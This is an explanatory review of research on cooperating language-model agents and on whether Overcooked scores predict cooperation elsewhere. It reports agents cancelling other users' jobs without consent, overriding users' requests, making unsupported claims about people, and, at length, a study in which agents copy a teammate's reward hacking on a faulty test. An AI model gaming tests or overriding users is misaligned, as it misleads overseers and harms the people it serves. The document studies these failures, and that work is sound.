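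Identical agents can also get in each other's way because they think alike. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, studied language-model agents that choose at the same moment without talking. If *N* agents pick from *K* targets with the same probabilities, the chance that they all pick different ones is at most

(1 − 1/*K*)(1 − 2/*K*) … (1 − (*N* − 1)/*K*)

Two identical agents choosing independently between two targets will pick different ones at most 50% of the time. The same limit applies when two clones meet head-on in a corridor. Asking each agent to predict the other doesn't reliably help, because both may make the same prediction and response. Yuan and colleagues had agents use assigned roles, such as leader and follower, to work out who should do what. In Overcooked, this raised output from 1.41 to 1.67 on a scale that adjusts for task difficulty.

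Some other failures have no equivalent in the standard kitchen. In the computing task, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per game on average, while Opus 5 never did. Games with this interference usually had higher total scores than games of the same scenario without it, so choosing agents by total score alone would favor those that ignored other people's wishes.

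In the group orders, agents of all four models tested made changes that went against the user's request in 65% to 77% of games. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 teams also made unsupported claims about people in more than half of their games, which an Overcooked cook can't do with its six actions. Opus 5 itself judged the claims, and nobody checked its judgements against human ones.

A chat channel doesn't always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams succeeded 81% of the time without direct messages and 70% with them, though both kinds of team could read shared patient notes. Anthropic has observed that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with a clear request and a clear result, but have trouble working as long-lived peers. The cooking game doesn't test either kind of relationship very well.

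### Copying a teammate's cheating

Language-model agents can imitate a teammate without training, just by reading its work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether they also copy rule-breaking, specifically reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the measure of success.

Agents received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular test inputs, so an agent could pass the faulty test only by cheating. The instructions also told agents to report a task they couldn't complete as described. Vaid ran 17 experiments, most of them with GPT-5.6 Luna.

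When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% cheated after the record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. The agents that cheated in the first experiment wrote their own code, so they had copied the idea but not the text. Claude Opus 5.5 instead reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

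Copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Agents seem to treat an accepted cheat as permission, and even a rejected one shows them how to cheat.

Warnings worked best early. After an honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the record showed it as accepted.

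Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheaters among the others rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. So cheating can spread through a large network, but how far depends heavily on the task.

Ranking teams by the number of tests passed would have put the cheating teams first. Choosing demonstrations by score creates the same problem. Carroll and colleagues discarded kitchen recordings with very low scores, which makes sense when only real soup earns points. A similar filter on Vaid's data would keep the cheating attempts and discard the honest ones, so a clone trained on the filtered data would learn to cheat.

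The standard kitchen can't reveal this problem because it has no rule that a cook could break to score more. Researchers could add one, such as a rule to rinse every dish, while still giving full points for soup delivered in unrinsed dishes and counting the violations separately. Pairing a careful cook with a careless one would show whether the careful cook starts skipping the rinse too.

### Does a kitchen ranking carry over?

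If the best agents in Overcooked were usually the best in other cooperative tasks too, the game would be useful for choosing agents despite its omissions. None of the studies named so far was designed to test this.

*VS-Bench* allows a rough check because it published scores for the same fifteen models in Overcooked and nine other games. The table gives the Spearman rank correlation between the models' scores in Overcooked and in each of five of those games. A value of 1 means the models rank in the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order.

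| Other game | Players' interests | Rank correlation with Overcooked |
|---|---|---|
| Knights Archers Zombies | Shared | 0.91 |
| Hanabi | Shared | 0.52 |
| Battle of the Colors | Partly conflicting | 0.82 |
| Monster Hunt | Partly conflicting | 0.38 |
| Coin Dilemma | Partly conflicting | −0.12 |

The high values are less impressive than they look. The same four models took the top four places in all three games with shared interests. All four are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and these models may be better at most things. The other eleven played Overcooked about as badly as a random player, so their ranking in that game is mostly noise.

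The order of the top four models changes between games. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in Overcooked but third in both Hanabi and Knights Archers Zombies. In Coin Dilemma, where players can gain at each other's expense, the two best Overcooked models scored below a random player.

Rankings of methods don't carry over reliably to other settings either. Yuan and colleagues tested six existing ways of prompting agents in Overcooked and two other settings. The best of the six varied by setting, although their own method came first in all three. The 2026 audit of memory likewise found that memory helped in every scenario from two other sets of games but in none of the kitchens.

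To test properly whether kitchen scores predict cooperation elsewhere, researchers would need a few dozen agents that differ in how well they cooperate. They would rank the agents by their kitchen scores with unfamiliar partners, then rank them again in a different cooperative task. They would also need each agent's score on similar work done alone. Without the solo scores, a strong correlation between the rankings might only mean that capable agents do well at both tasks.
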